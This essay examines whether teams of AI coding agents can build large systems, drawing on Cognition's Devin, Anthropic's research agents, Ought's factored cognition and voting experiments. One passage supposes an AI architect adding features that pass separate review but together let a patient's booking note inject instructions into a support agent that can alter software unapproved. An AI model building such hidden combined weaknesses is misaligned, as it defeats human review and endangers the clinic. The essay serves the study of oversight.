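Walden Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagined asking a team of agents for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One agent builds the background and another builds the bird. The first misunderstands and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. Giving both agents the original request would prevent that, but the bird and the background could still have completely different visual styles, because neither agent can see what the other is doing.

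Yan concluded that agents should share the full record of their work instead of just messages, because "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that draws a cartoon bird has chosen a style, even if it never mentions it. The simplest way to follow this advice is to have one agent do everything in sequence.

That works until the history no longer fits in the context window. For longer jobs, Yan suggested using a second model to compress the history into the key events and decisions. He warned that this is hard to get right and that the agent will still reach a limit eventually. Whoever designs the compression has to predict which decisions will matter later. A summary of the clinic's booking code might well omit that the module stores local time. When two of McKinney's projects approached 100,000 lines, agents began to struggle with the bloated code that earlier agents had written.

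Yan (2026) revised the advice ten months later in *Multi-Agents*. Cognition had found some teams that worked, mostly ones in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes the code. For example, a separate review agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. The reviewer works best when it starts with none of Devin's context. Yan argues that it then has to reason from the code itself and can question the user's mistakes, and that models make poorer decisions as their context grows. So a reviewer does better without the shared context that agents need when they build together. The figures come from Cognition, which sells both agents, and they don't include how many bugs the reviewer missed.

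Cognition also lets a manager agent divide a larger job among child agents. Yan reports that managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and assumed that the child agents had information nobody had sent them. The child agents didn't share their discoveries with the rest of the team unless Cognition's engineers worked to make that happen. Yan still considers free negotiation among large networks of agents "mostly a distraction".

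The day after Yan's first essay, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which seems to give the opposite advice. It describes a lead agent that plans a search and has several others search at the same time. This team beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team found them, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed. One company's board doesn't depend on another's, so the agents' findings can't conflict.

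But Anthropic also wrote that work with many dependencies is a poor fit for such teams, and that most coding tasks contain fewer pieces that agents can do in parallel than research does. The two companies therefore largely agreed about software. Much of the 90.2% gain may also have come from using more tokens. Teams used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of web searching, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

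Anthropic's team of agents still depended on one agent that had the whole question. When this lead agent gave only a short instruction, such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others repeated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent also saves its plan outside its context window, because it would otherwise lose part of the plan on a long task. An AI architect with a big enough job therefore also needs to keep its design in a document.

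### A shared document

A document is easy to copy, outlasts any agent's session and gives every worker the same information. Its main weakness is that it only stores decisions, so somebody still has to notice when one is missing, make it and write it down. Naur's compiler case also shows that people can read about a design and still miss how it applies to their own change.

The workers could maintain the document themselves. Suppose the clinic's rules don't mention time zones, and each agent is told to record any choice that might affect another part before continuing. The booking agent adds "store all times in UTC", and the no-show agent reads this before comparing a start time with the clock. This works only if the booking agent recognises that its choice affects others and records it before the no-show agent starts. If both start together, they may add contradictory rules. The document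 can record the design so that an architect doesn't have to remember it, but someone with authority still has to judge which rule to keep.

A short document also leaves out most of the implicit decisions that worried Yan. Recording everything wouldn't solve this for a large team. If each of 100 agents leaves a record of 50,000 tokens, the full history is five million tokens, or five times what fits in a million-token window.

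### Nobody

The remaining possibility comes from AI safety research, where Paul Christiano proposed building a capable system out of many copies of a weaker one, each doing a small piece of thinking. Ought, a non-profit research group, studied whether thinking can be divided this way and called the idea factored cognition. In a July progress update, Ought (2018) asked whether difficult questions can be split into pieces for "individual agents who don't know the big picture".

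For example, suppose someone asks how many hours of appointments the clinic loses to no-shows each year. The worker who gets this question splits it into three. One colleague sees only "How many appointments did the clinic book last year?" and finds that it was 20,000. Another finds that patients miss 6% of them, and a third finds that the average appointment lasts a quarter of an hour. The first worker then calculates 20,000 × 0.06 × 0.25 = 300 hours. Anyone whose question was too hard could split it again. The tree of questions can grow as large as necessary, while each person does only a few minutes' work and nobody follows all the reasoning.

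The example is easy because the three numbers don't affect each other. If the question is "How should the clinic's booking system work?", one worker might decide how to store appointments and another when to free a slot, and their answers might not fit together. A supporter of factored cognition could reply that the worker who divides the question should first ask "What do these parts have to agree on?" Other workers could divide that question too, so the architecture would come out of many small tasks. This is possible in principle, but someone has to think of asking the question, and whoever answers it may need to know a lot about both parts.

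Ought tested some of this with human volunteers. In its relay trials, people took turns at mathematical programming puzzles that would take one player 20 to 90 minutes to solve. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to the next. In its end-of-year report, Ought (2018) said that 98 people had signed up and that players had taken 281 turns on 40 puzzles, solving four of them.

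That result is poor, but it is weak evidence about whether such work can be divided. The turns totaled about 47 hours, or 70 minutes per puzzle, and 15 of the puzzles got fewer than five turns. There was no comparable group of people who each worked alone, and some of the players couldn't have solved the puzzles by themselves. The players could also read the whole problem, so the trials limited their time more than they limited how much of the problem they could see.

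The players' failures are more informative. Some spent their ten minutes reading what others had tried. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one puzzle, and a one-line mistake in the code survived to the end because nobody had time to find it. One player recalled doing best when the notes contained a clear next step that didn't require understanding the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But an earlier player had to understand the puzzle well enough to know it needed such a test.

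Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions that came closer to factored cognition. Participants split questions into a tree and usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Most of the questions came from reading comprehension tests. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. The participants also needed shared norms, which they collected in a document.

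AI agents have since done much better on a task that suits this approach. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. A separate agent handled each move and received only the information it needed.

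To correct mistakes, several copies of the model chose each move independently, and the system accepted a move once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each copy is right with probability *p* and the only competitor is one wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If *p* is 0.99, a single agent makes a mistake about once every 100 moves. If a move must lead by four votes to be chosen, a wrong move wins about once in 96 million votes, so the system has about a 99% chance of making all million moves correctly. In the experiment, it completed the puzzle without an error.

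This is strong evidence that agents who see almost nothing can carry out an enormous task. But Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step, and they describe finding a good decomposition as a separate open question. Voting also requires that no wrong answer is more popular than the right one. For the clinic, neither local time nor UTC is wrong, so ten agents building the booking part could vote unanimously for local time while ten building the no-show part vote unanimously for UTC. Voting removes random mistakes, but not conflicts between reasonable answers to separate questions.

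### Are a thousand copies one mind?

One argument is that copies of a model could each design a part of the system, and the parts would fit together without an architect, a document or any messages. The copies have had the same training, so they have the same knowledge and habits. Brooks valued a single designer largely for making small choices consistently out of habit. If copies of a model do this too, a thousand of them are in effect one designer.

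The experiments count against this. In Khatua and colleagues' pairs and Mediratta and colleagues' Claude Opus 4.8 pairs, both agents ran the same model. These pairs still did far worse than a single agent when each agent knew only its own request, so shared training did not come close to making up for the information they didn't share.

Part of the reason is chance. Anthropic found that its agents make different decisions from one run to the next even with identical prompts. Meyerson and colleagues' voting relies on this variation, since asking ten copies would be pointless if they all made the same mistakes. But if two copies have a 99% chance of agreeing on each of 100 independent choices, they have only a 37% chance of agreeing on all of them. Not every disagreement matters, but a single one broke the clinic's system.

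The argument would fail even if the model had no randomness. Such a model gives the same answer to the same prompt, but agents that build different parts have different prompts and read different code. An agent writing a screen for the clinic's staff has good reason to use local time, and one comparing times with a server's clock has good reason to use UTC. Two identical copies could therefore make this mistake every time. Yan similarly thinks that Devin and its reviewer are less alike than one person doing both jobs, because what agents do depends on their context.

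A single designer has habits and remembers earlier decisions. Copies of a model share habits, but they share a memory of the design only if someone gives them one. The shared habits probably make them agree more often than strangers would, especially about conventions that most programmers follow, so an architect can leave more unsaid when instructing them.

### What happens to short tasks?

If a person keeps control of the architecture, agents' tasks can stay short. An agent needs only a few minutes to write a function that returns how many minutes ago an appointment started, and a reviewer can check the result. But the system can't safely outgrow the person's understanding. An architect who spends ten minutes on each change that affects several modules can consider 48 in an eight-hour day. Cursor's agents made about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak. If only 1% of those had affected the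 architecture, eight hours at that rate would have given the architect 80 to consider.

If an AI system is responsible for the architecture, its own task is long even when the tasks it hands out are short. The person has in effect asked it to build a booking system and keep it working as the clinic's needs change. That goal has no natural end, and no set of tests covers it completely, so the architect isn't easy to supervise even though the agents working under it are. People who hoped that short tasks would make AI easier to supervise wanted to avoid giving it goals like this.

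Reviewing each part of a design separately can miss problems caused by how the parts combine. Suppose an AI architect adds three features to the clinic's system. Patients can type a note when they book. A support agent reads the notes and answers questions. The same agent can install small fixes without approval, so that the system recovers quickly at night. A reviewer who sees one feature at a time could reasonably accept all three. But together they let anyone who books an appointment write a note that tries to persuade the agent to change the clinic's software. A reviewer won't find this problem by reading any one part more carefully, whether it arose by accident or an AI system intended it.

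If factored cognition worked for architecture, it would avoid the problem, because even dividing the system would consist of short tasks that people could check. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes its aim as supervising the reasoning steps directly instead of only the final result. But checking steps separately has proved difficult. In a later trial, Ought showed each participant one step of a short argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. This exposed some invalid arguments, but participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even in arguments of at most five steps.

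### Approving an AI's design

A compromise is to have an AI system propose the architecture and a person approve it. People can often understand designs they couldn't have come up with, so this should allow larger systems than a human architect could manage alone. But the approval is worth little unless the person would recognise a bad design.

The person therefore needs a description short enough to read properly. It should cover what each module hides, what other modules may assume about it, and which rules apply to all modules. It should also give the reasons for these choices and the alternatives the AI system rejected. A diagram of boxes and arrows isn't enough, because it leaves out rules such as the clinic's time zone.

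After reading a description of the design, a person can test whether they understand it by predicting the effect of a change, such as which parts would have to change if the clinic opened a branch in Chicago. If they can't answer, they are accepting the proposal on trust. Their prediction may still be wrong, so an agent could check it by making the change in a throwaway version of the system and reporting which parts it had to alter.

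It would also help to ask for a second design from an agent that hasn't seen the first. If one design stores times in UTC and the other in local time, the person approving them learns that there is a decision to make. Variation between copies causes trouble when they build parts of one system, but it is useful here. Two copies may still share a blind spot, which the comparison won't reveal. The more alike the copies are, the less the person can rely on one to check another. Yan accepts this risk when looking for bugs because he assumes that the models' training is good. The risk is harder to accept when the review is meant to find out whether an AI system's decisions can be trusted.

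Approval must also cover the program that agents build. Automatic checks can reject a dependency that the design forbids, and a rule can require the person's approval for any change to the design. Dependency checks won't catch a module that misreads a start time, so someone also has to test the whole system.

Even a careful reader will miss things. In thirty years, almost nobody spotted the sorting flaw in Parnas's tiny index program. A person with 80 proposals to read in a day will miss far more, and may begin to approve them unread. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as output rose. A company that wants real approval would have to limit its agents' architectural changes to the pace at which the person can consider them.
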